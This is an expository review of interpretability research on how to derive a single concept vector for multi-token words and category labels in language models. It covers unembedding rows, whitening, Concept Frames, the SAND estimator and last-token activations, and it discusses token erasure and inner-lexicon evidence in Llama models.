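# Deriving a single concept vector for multi-token words and category labels

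## Words, tokens and what a concept vector is for

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Internally, it represents the text as vectors, lists of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as arrows in a space with as many dimensions. Much research on how these models work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, a family of claims that concepts such as "female", "French" or "mammal" correspond to directions in the model's vector spaces. To test such a claim, a researcher first needs a concept vector, a single vector that stands for the concept.

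A language model has vectors for the entries in its vocabulary and for the positions in a text. Most words, names and categories are neither, so the model has no ready-made concept vector for them. Researchers use several methods to derive one from the vectors the model does have, and their conclusions about linearity and hierarchy depend partly on the method.

### Tokens

The pieces of text are tokens, each a whole word or part of one, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training, using a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Meta's Llama-2-7b, which appears throughout this literature, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the later Llama-3-8b has 128,000.

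This procedure usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces based on frequency rather than meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Neither "north" nor "east" is among them. "Hawaii" becomes two tokens with a capital letter and four without. Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, adds "patrolling", which becomes "pat" and "rolling", and "New York City", which becomes three tokens that are each a real word. Feucht points out that a bigger vocabulary would only partly solve the problem, because even a tokenizer with an entry for every word would still split the names of concepts that are several words long.

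A multi-token word is any word, name or phrase that the tokenizer splits into two or more tokens. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for most models, fewer than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual lexicon fit into a single token. That figure counts a rare Polish noun the same as "dog", so it greatly understates the share of single-token words in ordinary English text. But anyone who wants vectors for thousands of concepts will soon run out of single-token words.

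The same tokens also appear in unrelated words. In the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2 models, the tokens "ad" and "mit" spell "admit" in one order and *mitad*, Spanish for "half", in the other. Valois and colleagues reject a simple average of the tokens' fixed vectors because it would be identical for both words.

### Hidden states and the unembedding matrix

A lookup table gives each token in a text a starting vector, which the model's layers (32 in Llama-2-7b) then update one after another. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called the hidden state, or activation, and has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7b. Each occurrence of a word such as "mammal" therefore has its own hidden state at every layer.

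Within each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. In the models discussed here, attention is causal, meaning that each position can draw on its own token and earlier ones but not on later ones. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "Space Needle", the tower in Seattle. At "Space", the text could still continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so the model cannot add information about Seattle until it reaches "Needle". A famous name can sometimes be recognised before it ends, as with "The Eiff...", but the hidden state at an early token may reflect only a fragment of the word. The word's last token is the earliest position that can draw on the whole word.

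To predict what comes next, the model takes the hidden state at the prompt's final token after the last layer and compares it with the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a row with the final hidden state is that token's logit, a raw score, and a function called softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. In the notation of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*:

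P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

Here x is the prompt, λ(x) is the final hidden state, γ(y) is the unembedding row of token y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. (Park and colleagues call λ(x) an "embedding", which is easily confused with the lookup table at the input.) Unlike a hidden state, an unembedding row is the same in every context. It is the model's closest equivalent to a dictionary entry, but it represents a token, which may be only part of a word.

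### Three senses of "linear"

"Concepts are directions" can mean at least three things, which Park and colleagues set apart.

A concept vector can represent a difference between words. The direction from "man" to "woman" is the same as the direction from "king" to "queen", and if other such pairs share it, it represents male versus female. The idea goes back to word2vec, a method from 2013 that gave every word in its vocabulary one fixed vector, so researchers didn't have to decide how to obtain a word's vector.

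It can also be a claim about readability. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. If that sum separates French texts from English ones, the probe's weights represent the distinction.

A claim that a vector represents a concept may also be about control. In this sense, a vector represents the distinction between English and French if adding it to the hidden state switches the output from English to French without changing anything else. Researchers call this intervention steering.

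The softmax formula ties differences to readability. Divide the probability of "queen" by the probability of "king", and the sum in the denominator cancels:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between the two rows is thus already a linear probe for which of the two words comes next. If the differences for all male/female pairs are parallel, a single direction works as the probe for every pair. Park and colleagues prove a corresponding result for steering the model, and obtain steering vectors from the same word pairs after whitening, a linear change of coordinates. Given the prompt "Long live the", Llama-2-7b ranks "king" first. As they add more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" moves to the top and "king" drops out of the five most likely tokens.

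These links hold for vectors that meet the definitions exactly, but vectors estimated from data may not meet them. A trained probe can pick up correlations. For example, if the French texts in its training data are mostly about men, its weights may partly encode "male", whereas the difference between a French word and its English translation would not. A vector can also identify a concept well but control it poorly. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for the parent nodes in hierarchies of places, people, organisms and the like. For organisms in the model Qwen3 14B, the vectors picked out the right parent with an accuracy of 0.80. But when the researchers used the same vectors to swap one parent for another, the new parent became more probable than the old one in only 12% of cases.

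The hypothesis may also be too simple for some of what models represent. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as h = c₁ + … + cₙ, which means that a hidden state is the sum of the vectors of the concepts it encodes. A sum ignores order, so the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 get the same vector unless every combination of a number and a position is a separate concept. The same problem arises with "admit" and *mitad*. Some concepts are also inherently multi-dimensional, according to a 2024 result by Engels and colleagues that *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews. A better method for deriving a single vector would not help with these concepts.

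### Why the early theory had one token per word

The derivation with "king" and "queen" needs each word to have its own row. "Princess" has none in Llama-2-7b, whose tokenizer splits it into "prin" and "cess". Its probability is a product of two predictions:

P(princess | x) = P(prin | x) × P(cess | x, prin)

Each factor has its own final hidden state and its own normalising sum, so there is generally no single vector γ(princess) whose dot product with λ(x) could serve the same purpose as that of γ(queen) above. Park, Choe and Veitch keep the mathematics exact by treating outputs as single words in their theory, and they leave multi-token words out of their experiments.

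This was a sensible way to start a theory, but it leaves out a lot. It excludes most named people and places. Valois and colleagues also mention the concept "vegetarian", which in their example applies only to multi-token words such as "meatless" and "herbivore". Sakata and colleagues make this objection to later work on hierarchies in the unembedding matrix, which cannot handle a relation such as "Babe Ruth is a baseball player". They add that studying the output matrix alone captures only a small part of what a model can represent, since many relations appear in the intermediate layers.

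Some evidence also suggests that models handle multi-token words as units. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes attention heads (the separate components of an attention layer) that raise the probability of a word's later tokens as well as the next one. It proposes that these heads carry the whole concept, such as "waxwing", from one place in the text to another. If so, the model holds something like a vector for the word, and the unembedding matrix is the wrong place to look for it.

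### Form, sense, entity, membership

Even after a researcher has chosen where to look, the vector found there could stand for at least four different things.

A word's vector also depends on its form. "King" and "king" are different tokens, so they have different rows in the embedding matrix. Hidden states carry form too. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) point out that a model may encode that "boat" is lowercase, begins with "b" and rhymes with "coat". They tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on Llama-2-7b, using the hidden state at each word's last token. With the raw vectors, the right answer was the nearest neighbour 47% of the time. This rose to 80% after they multiplied the vectors by a matrix built from attention heads that copy word meanings. They attribute the poor raw result to interference from information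 unrelated to meaning. On that reading, the raw hidden state for "Athens" represents both the city and the spelling of its name.

One word form can have several senses ("real" is an English adjective and the currency of Brazil), and one sense can have several forms ("car", "automobile"). A vector that is right for a form therefore cannot be right for every sense of it. When Feucht and colleagues gave the model currency names with no context, its accuracy on country-and-currency analogies was much lower than with the prefix "You will have to pay in". They suspect that this sort of ambiguity caused the difference.

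An entity is a particular thing in the world, such as Babe Ruth or the Space Needle. You can learn little about it from the separate parts of its name, and it may have more than one name. A vector for New York City as an entity should also work for "NYC", but a vector for the name's form need not.

The last case is membership of a category, a property that many things share. The category is easily confused with its label, the word that names it. If the tokenizer keeps "mammal" whole, the word's unembedding row measures how strongly a context favors "mammal" as the next token. A vector for "is a mammal" should pick out what "dog", "tiger" and "whale" have in common and "car" lacks. The two can differ sharply. After "I have a", many people would continue with "dog" but hardly anyone with "mammal". A membership vector should raise the logits of all the members, but adding the row for "mammal"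 to the final hidden state raises the logit of "mammal" by the row's squared length and the logit of "dog" only by the dot product of the two rows.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes this requirement precise. Slides on the same work (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025) use "is an animal" as the example. After whitening, its vector should have the same dot product with the row of every animal word, so that adding it shifts all of their logits equally. Sakata and colleagues also build membership vectors, with names such as "part-of:Asia", for use on hidden states. Unlike a label's vector, a membership vector can be checked against facts about what belongs to the category. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly classifies "dolphin" as a cetacean but also wrongly classifies it as a fish.

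Building a membership vector requires a list of members, which studies often take from WordNet, a lexical database that groups words with a shared meaning into sets called synsets, such as {car, automobile, auto}. "Is a kind of" relations link the synsets into a graph, in which "dog" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". Because a word can belong to several synsets, the researcher has to pick a sense before looking up the categories above it. *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (2023) used the first sense listed for each word and noted that this is sometimes not the intended one.

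### Five recipes

In the formulas below, a word w has the tokens t₁ … tₙ, h(tᵢ) is the hidden state at token tᵢ after a chosen layer, and v is the resulting concept vector.

- Unembedding row: v(w) = γ(w) if w is a single token. For longer words, one can average the rows: v(w) = (1/n) Σ γ(tᵢ).
- Last-token vector: v(w) = h(tₙ).
- Mean pooling, over all the tokens of the word: v(w) = (1/n) Σ h(tᵢ).
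- Prompt averaging, over m prompts that contain the word: v(w) = (1/m) Σ vⱼ(w), where vⱼ(w) is the word's vector in prompt j.
- Member averaging, over the k members of a category C: v(C) = (1/k) Σ v(wᵢ).

Prompt averaging and member averaging combine vectors that another recipe has already produced, so a study that reports "the mean over the members" must also have chosen how to compute each member's vector. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* uses three of the recipes in one experiment. Sakata and colleagues represent a child such as "Osaka" by its last-token vector and a parent such as "Eastern Asia" by mean pooling, and they compare their own membership vectors with a baseline that averages the children. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) also uses member averaging, to test whether representations reflect categories. It leaves one concept out, averages the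 remaining members of each category, and checks which average is closest to the concept left out. Language models generally place around 90% of the 1,112 concepts in the correct one of 18 categories.

Valois and colleagues keep a word's unembedding rows side by side, in order, as a matrix they call a frame, rather than combining them into a single vector. This preserves the difference between "admit" and *mitad*, but it requires a new definition of similarity, since the ordinary angle between two vectors does not apply to matrices with different numbers of columns.

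## Taking the vector from the unembedding matrix

The easiest way to get a concept vector is to look it up in the unembedding matrix. If the tokenizer keeps a word whole, the word has its own row, which anyone with the model's weights can read without running the model. Park, Choe and Veitch built their theory on these rows. The angles between raw rows are arbitrary, so they don't compare the rows directly, and most of their method deals with this problem.

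### The recipe

A researcher first has to find the right token, because a word has different tokens with and without a capital letter, and with and without the space that precedes it in running text. In their later work on categories, Park and colleagues give " dog", " cats" and " Tiger" as examples of mammal tokens, all with the leading space.

The next step is to subtract the average of all the rows and whiten the result:

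g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

For Llama-2-7b, E[γ] is the mean of 32,000 rows, and Cov(γ) is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix showing how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across the vocabulary. Multiplying by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) rotates the space to axes along which the rows' coordinates are uncorrelated, divides by the standard deviation along each axis, and rotates back. This shrinks the directions in which the rows vary widely and stretches those in which they barely differ, so that the variance is the same in every direction.

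Subtracting the mean matters for the vector of a single word, but not for a difference such as "queen" minus "king", where the mean cancels. Adding the same vector to every row changes none of the model's probabilities, so the rows have no natural zero point. If they share a large component, any two of them will look similar. Park and colleagues choose the mean as the zero point because a random word's projection onto any direction is then close to zero, as it should be for a word unrelated to the concept.

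### Why raw angles are arbitrary

In two dimensions, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Tripling the first coordinate of every row turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are about 37° apart. If we also divide the first coordinate of every hidden state by three, all the dot products stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. Two words that looked unrelated by angle now look similar, even though the model behaves identically.

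Park and colleagues state this in general form. Replace each row γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β and each final hidden state λ(x) by A^(−⊤)λ(x), where A is any invertible matrix and β any vector. The new logit is

(A^(−⊤)λ(x)) · (Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x) · γ(y) + λ(x) · A^(−1)β

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. The prediction loss depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it is the same in every such set of coordinates. The ordinary dot product between two rows therefore isn't guaranteed to mean anything.

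The same argument explains why whitening doesn't have to change the model's output. Whitening sets A to Cov(γ)^(−1/2), so the probabilities stay the same if the hidden states are multiplied by Cov(γ)^(1/2). Without this second step, the dot products of the whitened rows with the hidden states aren't logits.

### The causal inner product

If training doesn't settle which angles are meaningful, some other criterion must. An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, and it determines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is the most familiar example. Park and colleagues look for a causal inner product, under which the directions of causally separable concepts are always at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English/French and male/female are separable, since "king", "queen", *roi* and *reine* fill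 all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian aren't, because a word can't make both switches at once.

In principle, one could find the rule that makes every separable pair of concepts orthogonal by collecting the directions of many concepts and solving for it. That would take far too many concepts, so Park and colleagues use a statistical shortcut. Knowing that a randomly drawn token is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman, so the two concepts' readings on a random row of the unembedding matrix should be uncorrelated.

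To see how this leads to whitening, write the unknown inner product of two vectors a and b as aᵀMb, for some matrix M. Let γ̄_W be the direction of concept W among the rows, such as the shared direction of "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". Park and colleagues prove that, under a causal inner product, the steering vector for W is Mγ̄_W. The reading of W on a row γ is the dot product of γ with that vector. For two separable concepts W and Z, uncorrelated readings mean that

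γ̄_Wᵀ M Cov(γ) M γ̄_Z = 0

whereas orthogonality requires γ̄_Wᵀ M γ̄_Z = 0. With M = Cov(γ)^(−1), the middle of the first expression collapses and the two conditions become the same. Computing aᵀCov(γ)^(−1)b is also exactly what one does by whitening a and b and taking their ordinary dot product. This is also why whitened coordinates are convenient: the vector that measures a concept and the vector that steers it coincide there.

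Whitening is one of many matrices that satisfy the derivation's conditions, which leave one free parameter for every dimension of the space. Park and colleagues use the simplest and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing among them. The assumption concerns tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, since French and "male" might well be correlated in real text. But a uniform draw gives a fragment such as "cess" the same weight as "the", so fragments that aren't words help determine the coordinates in which words are compared.

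Park and colleagues tested the result on 27 concepts, each defined by counterfactual pairs, meaning pairs of words that differ only in that concept. In Llama-2-7b, most separable concepts came out nearly orthogonal after whitening. To their surprise, most were nearly orthogonal before whitening too. The difference showed in particular cases. The direction from frequent to infrequent words ("bad" to "terrible") overlapped with many unrelated concepts in the raw coordinates and much less in the whitened ones, and English-to-French looked unrelated to French-to-German until whitening brought out the connection. In Google's Gemma-2B the raw dot product did not capture meaning, while the whitened one still did. They suggest that this may be because Gemma uses the same matrix for its input vectors and its unembedding rows, which would give the zero point a meaning. (Whether whitening reveals the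 orthogonality or partly produces it is a matter of dispute.)

### What speaks for it

Unlike methods based on hidden states, taking a row of the unembedding matrix requires no prompt or choice of layer, so two researchers who use the same token of the same model will get the same vector.

The row is also directly connected to the model's output. Adding a vector v to the final hidden state changes the logit of token y by v · γ(y), whatever the prompt, so one can calculate a steering vector's effect on every token's logit before running the model. An intervention in the middle of the network has to pass through the remaining layers, so its effect depends on the context.

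The evidence that rows encode concepts is fairly good, at least for words that have their own row. Park and colleagues averaged the differences over all but one of a concept's word pairs and projected the remaining pair's difference onto that average, then did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs lined up with the average much better than the random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part ("bus" and "seats"). They also used the French-to-Spanish direction, built only from rows, as a probe on hidden states from French and Spanish Wikipedia pages. It separated the two languages, while the male-to-female direction had no predictive power on the same pages. The probe is a harder test than the projection because the hidden states weren't used to construct the direction.

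### Which words survive the filter

All of this applies to words with a row of their own. When Park and colleagues assembled their pairs, mostly from an analogy collection called the Bigger Analogy Test Set, they discarded every pair in which either word was split. The numbers left for Llama-2-7b vary a lot:

| Relation | Example | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|
| noun to plural | album, albums | 63 |
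| verb to past form | accept, accepted | 47 |
| verb to -ing form | add, adding | 31 |
| adjective to comparative | bad, worse | 19 |
| country to capital | Austria, Vienna | 15 |
| male to female | actor, actress | 11 |
| adjective to superlative | bad, worst | 9 |
| verb to -tion noun | compile, compilation | 8 |
| verb to -able adjective | accept, acceptable | 6 |
| adjective to un- adjective | able, unable | 5 |

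Some of the variation must come from the starting lists, but the pattern also fits byte-pair encoding, since words built with a prefix or suffix such as "un-" tend to be rarer than plurals and verb forms. The direction for "un-" is an average over five pairs in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the male-to-female direction is computed without "princess".

For their work on categories, Park and colleagues needed many more words and took them from WordNet. They assigned to each synset all the words found anywhere below it, added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised versions, and kept the synset only if at least 50 of the resulting words were in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets, compared with about 82,000 and 14,000 in WordNet 3.0. They don't report the number of words. The tokenizer isn't responsible for all of the reduction, because most synsets have little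 or nothing below them and would fail a 50-word minimum even if every word were a single token.

The remaining synsets skew towards the top of the hierarchy. "Animal" and "mammal" pass easily, while narrow groups of species or breeds tend to fail because they have few members and those members have rare names. Names of several words can't count towards the 50 at all. A synset could reach the minimum with only 13 nouns, since "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" count as four entries. Conclusions drawn from this sample are therefore about broad categories as represented by their most common members. They may also hold for the categories and members that were filtered out, but this sample can't be used to test that.

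Even a word that passes the filter may not have a clean vector. The French words *bas* ("low") and *est* ("east") are single tokens in Llama-2-7b, but Park and colleagues point out that the same tokens begin "basalt", "basilica", "estuary" and "estrogen". Each token has only one row for all of these uses. They can leave out words that are split, but they have no remedy for whole words that double as fragments, which they say add a lot of noise to their results.

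### One row for every sense

A row has no context, so it can't distinguish between the senses of a word. Nguyen and Leng (2025) object to counterfactual pairs for this reason in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. The pair "king" and "queen" could stand for male and female, but also for words beginning with "k" and "q", or for neighbouring cards in a deck. The card sense does come up in practice. Of the 15 prompts Park and colleagues used to test whether the male-to-female vector turns "king" into "queen", one is about a deck of cards and two are about lions.

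This criticism is right about single pairs but weaker against an average over many. "Man" and "woman" don't begin with "k" and "q", and "actor" and "actress" aren't playing cards, so differences peculiar to one pair tend to average out. Averaging should work tolerably well with 11 pairs but may not with five, and it won't help if the whole list shares the same ambiguity.

Some concepts have no suitable pairs. Nguyen and Leng give the example of truthfulness. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token in it is false. The unembedding matrix also provides no vectors for the intermediate layers, because it is applied only at the end of the model. Park and colleagues do not address those layers and leave open how the causal inner product would extend to them.

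### Averaging the rows of a longer word

For a word such as "princess", the obvious extension is to average the rows of its tokens. Besides making "admit" and *mitad* identical, the average gives up the direct connection to the output. Its dot product with the final hidden state is

λ(x) · (1/n) Σ γ(tᵢ) = (1/n) Σ λ(x) · γ(tᵢ)

which is the mean of the tokens' logits at one position, as though "prin" and "cess" were competing to come next. A prompt that makes "princess" very likely should give "prin" a high logit, but has no reason to do the same for "cess", which is useful only once "prin" is there.

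A word's tokens may also have little to do with its meaning. Feucht and colleagues note that the tokens of "northeastern" don't directly contribute to the word's meaning. An average of their rows will mostly reflect the other words in which those tokens occur. Averaging works best when the tokens are meaningful on their own, but even then "meatless" and "meatball" will have similar averages if they share the token "meat".

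### Words as frames

In the framework of Valois and colleagues, a word's rows become the columns of a matrix, in order:

W = [γ(t₁) γ(t₂) … γ(tₙ)]

For a three-token word in a model with 4,096 dimensions, W has 4,096 rows and three columns. It is a frame if it has full rank, meaning that its columns are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). The Frame Representation Hypothesis is the assumption that all words are frames. A single-token word is a frame with one column, so the framework includes the ordinary rows of the unembedding matrix as a special case. Its similarity measure keeps the whitening of Park and colleagues.

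Valois and colleagues define a Concept Frame as the centroid, or average, of the frames of words that share a concept. The words come from the Open Multilingual WordNet, which links synsets across languages, so the synset for "car" also contains the Spanish *coche* and *automóvil*. They build over 100,000 Concept Frames from more than 50 million words. A contrast such as male to female is the difference between two Concept Frames. This avoids having to match each male word with a female one, but without matching, any other systematic difference between the two lists will also end up in the result.

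Each word's matrix preserves the order of its tokens, but it's less clear what that order means in the average. Averaging combines the matrices column by column, and synonyms in different languages can be split into tokens at entirely different places, so the tokens averaged in the same column may have nothing in common.

The main empirical support for the hypothesis is a rank test. Valois and colleagues computed the rank of word matrices in several languages and found that over 99% had linearly independent columns, which they describe as the key observation behind the hypothesis. This result seems almost inevitable. Three or four vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution in a space with thousands of dimensions are linearly independent with probability one. They are also far from dependent, since the cosine of the angle between two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions is typically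 about 1/64. The rows of a trained unembedding matrix aren't random, but it is very unlikely that one would be an exact weighted sum of two or three others. Randomly chosen strings of tokens would presumably pass the test at about the same rate.

The test also doesn't depend on token order, even though frames were introduced to account for it. Swapping the columns of a matrix leaves its rank unchanged, so "admit" and *mitad* pass or fail together. A word that contains the same token twice always fails, because its matrix has two identical columns. Such words may well make up part of the remaining 1%.

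Valois and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They say that if one token's row were a multiple of another's, the model would always score the same token higher, and the other would be useless. That doesn't hold for negative multiples. If two rows are exact opposites, each token scores higher than the other for half of all possible hidden states. In any case, they accept that ruling out multiples isn't enough to ensure full rank in longer words. The rank test shows that the mathematics of frames can be applied to nearly all words, but it gives no reason to think that the model itself treats a word as a frame.

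Similarity between frames bears more directly on meaning, but shared tokens can confound it. Words with related meanings often share tokens, as "meatless" and "meatball" may, so any measure built from the tokens' rows will reflect shared spelling as well as shared meaning. A control group of unrelated words that share tokens would help separate the two.

### Generating text with a Concept Frame

Valois and colleagues also use the frames to guide text generation. At each step, Top-k Concept-Guided Decoding takes the model's k most likely continuations, computes how well each one correlates with a chosen Concept Frame, and keeps the best match. For example, if the text so far is "I like to" and the candidates are "beef", "football" and "fruits", decoding with the concept "vegetarian" keeps "fruits".

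Valois and colleagues ran this method on models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi 3 and Qwen-2-VL families. Guiding the text with concepts revealed gender and language biases and could expose harmful content. They think the method could also help reduce these problems, and they present it as a proof of concept.

Unlike steering, this guidance never modifies a hidden state. It picks among continuations that the model has already ranked highly, so the concept has no effect when k = 1 and can override the model's ranking when k is large. Successful guidance therefore shows that Concept Frames are a reasonable way to score text for a topic. A good list of vegetarian words might work as well, and its success would not be evidence about how the model represents vegetarianism.

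### Replacing word pairs with prompts

Nguyen and Leng derive the vector from hidden states instead of the rows of the unembedding matrix. They start from pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one. For each pair i, they subtract one hidden state from the other at a chosen layer to get a difference dᵢ. They then need to combine these differences into one direction.

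They treat the directions of the differences as random samples scattered around a true concept direction μ. The spread follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly the equivalent of a bell curve for directions, in which the density at a unit vector x is proportional to exp(κ μ · x). A larger κ means a tighter cluster. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the μ under which the observed directions are most probable, and the answer is simple: scale every difference to length one and add them up. Nguyen and Leng call the method SAND, for "Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences":

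v ∝ Σ dᵢ / ‖Ψdᵢ‖

Ψ determines how length is measured. In one version it is the identity, which gives ordinary Euclidean length. In the other, it is Cov(γ)^(1/2), taken from Park and colleagues, which brings the unembedding matrix back into the method. At the last layer, this second length is the standard deviation, over the whole vocabulary, of the changes in logits that dᵢ would cause. Each pair then counts equally in terms of its effect on the output.

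Without the division, the formula is the plain sum of the differences, which was already in wide use as Mean Difference. Nguyen and Leng found that all three versions gave very similar directions in Llama-2 chat models, with as few as six question-and-answer examples. They attribute the small effect of whitening to the matrix, whose rows are already spread almost equally in all directions. This fits the earlier finding that raw dot products work surprisingly well in Llama-2. Gemma would have been a more informative model to test, because raw dot products don't work well there.

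The reported gains are over principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which the data vary most. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting false answers, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 59.7% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, from 54.2% to 56.2% with the 13-billion-parameter one, and from 69.8% to 71.1% with the largest. On five other question sets, the gains ranged from a fraction of a point to nine points. These results show that the method works for a concept that rows can't express, but not that prompts are better than rows where both are available, because none of the comparisons involves a vector taken from the unembedding matrix.

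Nguyen and Leng also repeated the "king" and "queen" experiment. SAND moved the output towards "queen", as intended, while PCA moved it the other way. Part of this difference may be superficial, because a principal component has no inherent sign and reversing it would have corrected the direction. But the choice of sign does not explain why PCA also did worse with the French-to-Spanish vector, which shifted the output towards capital letters when it should not have affected the choice between "king" and "King".

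The framework defines a binary concept as a unit vector, so it doesn't test whether the concept is linear. Any collection of prompt pairs will produce some direction. The concentration κ would indicate whether the pairs share that direction, but the formula for v doesn't depend on κ, so a researcher has to check this separately.

For the "king" and "queen" experiment, Nguyen and Leng took word lists from Park and colleagues, added a space after each word, and used the hidden state at that space. Because the space comes after the whole word, the procedure would apply equally to "princess" and "queen". But their results don't separate single-token words from multi-token ones, so they don't show how good the vectors for multi-token words are.

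## Taking the activation at the word's last token

Many studies use the hidden state at the word's last token, whereas Nguyen and Leng read it at a space after the word. Every word has a last token, however the tokenizer splits it, so researchers no longer have to leave out multi-token terms such as "princess" or "New York City". But the method only works if the model has combined information from the word's tokens at that position by the layer the researcher chooses.

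### The procedure

This method runs the model on the word in a context and takes the hidden state at the word's final token, after a chosen layer, as the concept vector. Llama-2-7b splits "Athens" into "Ath" and "ens", so the vector comes from the position of "ens". For context, Feucht and colleagues, in their work on analogies, put the same phrase before every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" before cities and countries.

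Because attention is causal, the hidden state at "Ath" is the same whether "ens" or something else follows. Hidden states at tokens after "ens" can also contain information from the whole word, but they carry information about those later tokens too.

The last token is the first place where the model could assemble the word, but that doesn't show that the model does so there. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which tests hidden states for dictionary forms and inflections, uses the last token because earlier work located word-level meaning there. Most of that evidence comes from two 2024 studies.

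### Token erasure

To test whether the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" stores the word "Star", Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe takes one hidden state and predicts the token at a fixed offset, from three tokens back to one token ahead. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

They tested the probes on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", and kept only those the model completes correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b). They also used 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

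Contrary to expectation, the probes' accuracy at the last token of a name or multi-token word drops sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. The drop is much weaker at a name's first and middle tokens. When a name is a single token, the probes recover the token before it nearly 100% of the time, so the loss seems to be associated with combining several tokens rather than with being a name. Llama-3-8b shows a similar pattern.

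Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, and interpret it as a sign of a process that turns tokens into words. Erasure alone can't establish this, because it shows that the token information has been overwritten but not what overwrote it. The Wikipedia test is also flawed because they split the text into words at white space, which leaves punctuation attached, so the last token of "silences," would be the comma. The test on CounterFact names doesn't have this problem and gives much the same result.

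They also turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens that ends at position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

δ(t, i) is the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. The sum covers every position t in the sequence, with i = −1 and i = −2. A fall counts in the sequence's favour if the forgotten token lies inside it, and against it if the token lies outside.

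On 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b, it picked out about 900, of which only 5% were multi-token words or names. There were more long phrases such as "gold medalists", perhaps because the larger vocabulary splits fewer words into several tokens. The method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles, partly because it ignores sequences that appear only once. Erasure is clear on average, but the score is a poor test of whether the model has assembled a particular word.

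### The inner lexicon

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) studies what replaces a word's tokens and argues that models have an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. The figures below are for Llama-2-7b; Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed similar trends.

They took words that have their own token and split them at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the hidden state at the last token with every entry in the model's input embedding table. At the best layer, the closest entry was the intact word's more than 80% of the time. They also misspelled words by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, which usually makes the tokenizer split the word. The hidden state at the last token matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of these cases.

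Words that naturally have several tokens have no vocabulary entry to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model put it into words. Their prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the word's last-token vector in place of X. The model wrote the correct word in 64% of cases at the best layers. For 22.6% of the words, it failed at every layer.

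A vector that only listed the word's tokens might also pass this test. The erasure results are evidence against this, because linear probes have trouble reading the tokens from the activation at a word's last token. If the model can still spell the word, the token information can't have been lost, so it is probably encoded in a different form.

Kaplan and colleagues found further evidence using nonwords, which they made by shuffling tokens between real words while keeping first tokens at the start and last tokens at the end. A classifier that labels each vector by its four nearest neighbours distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at the last token, but only 61% at the second-to-last. The last-token vector therefore contains information about whether a real word has just been completed.

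They also showed that the model uses the result. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. With country names split in two, the model completed "The capital of [country] is" correctly 88% of the time. Removing the feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name, in about 5% of layers, reduced this to 41%, while removing the same number of outputs at random reduced it to 74%.

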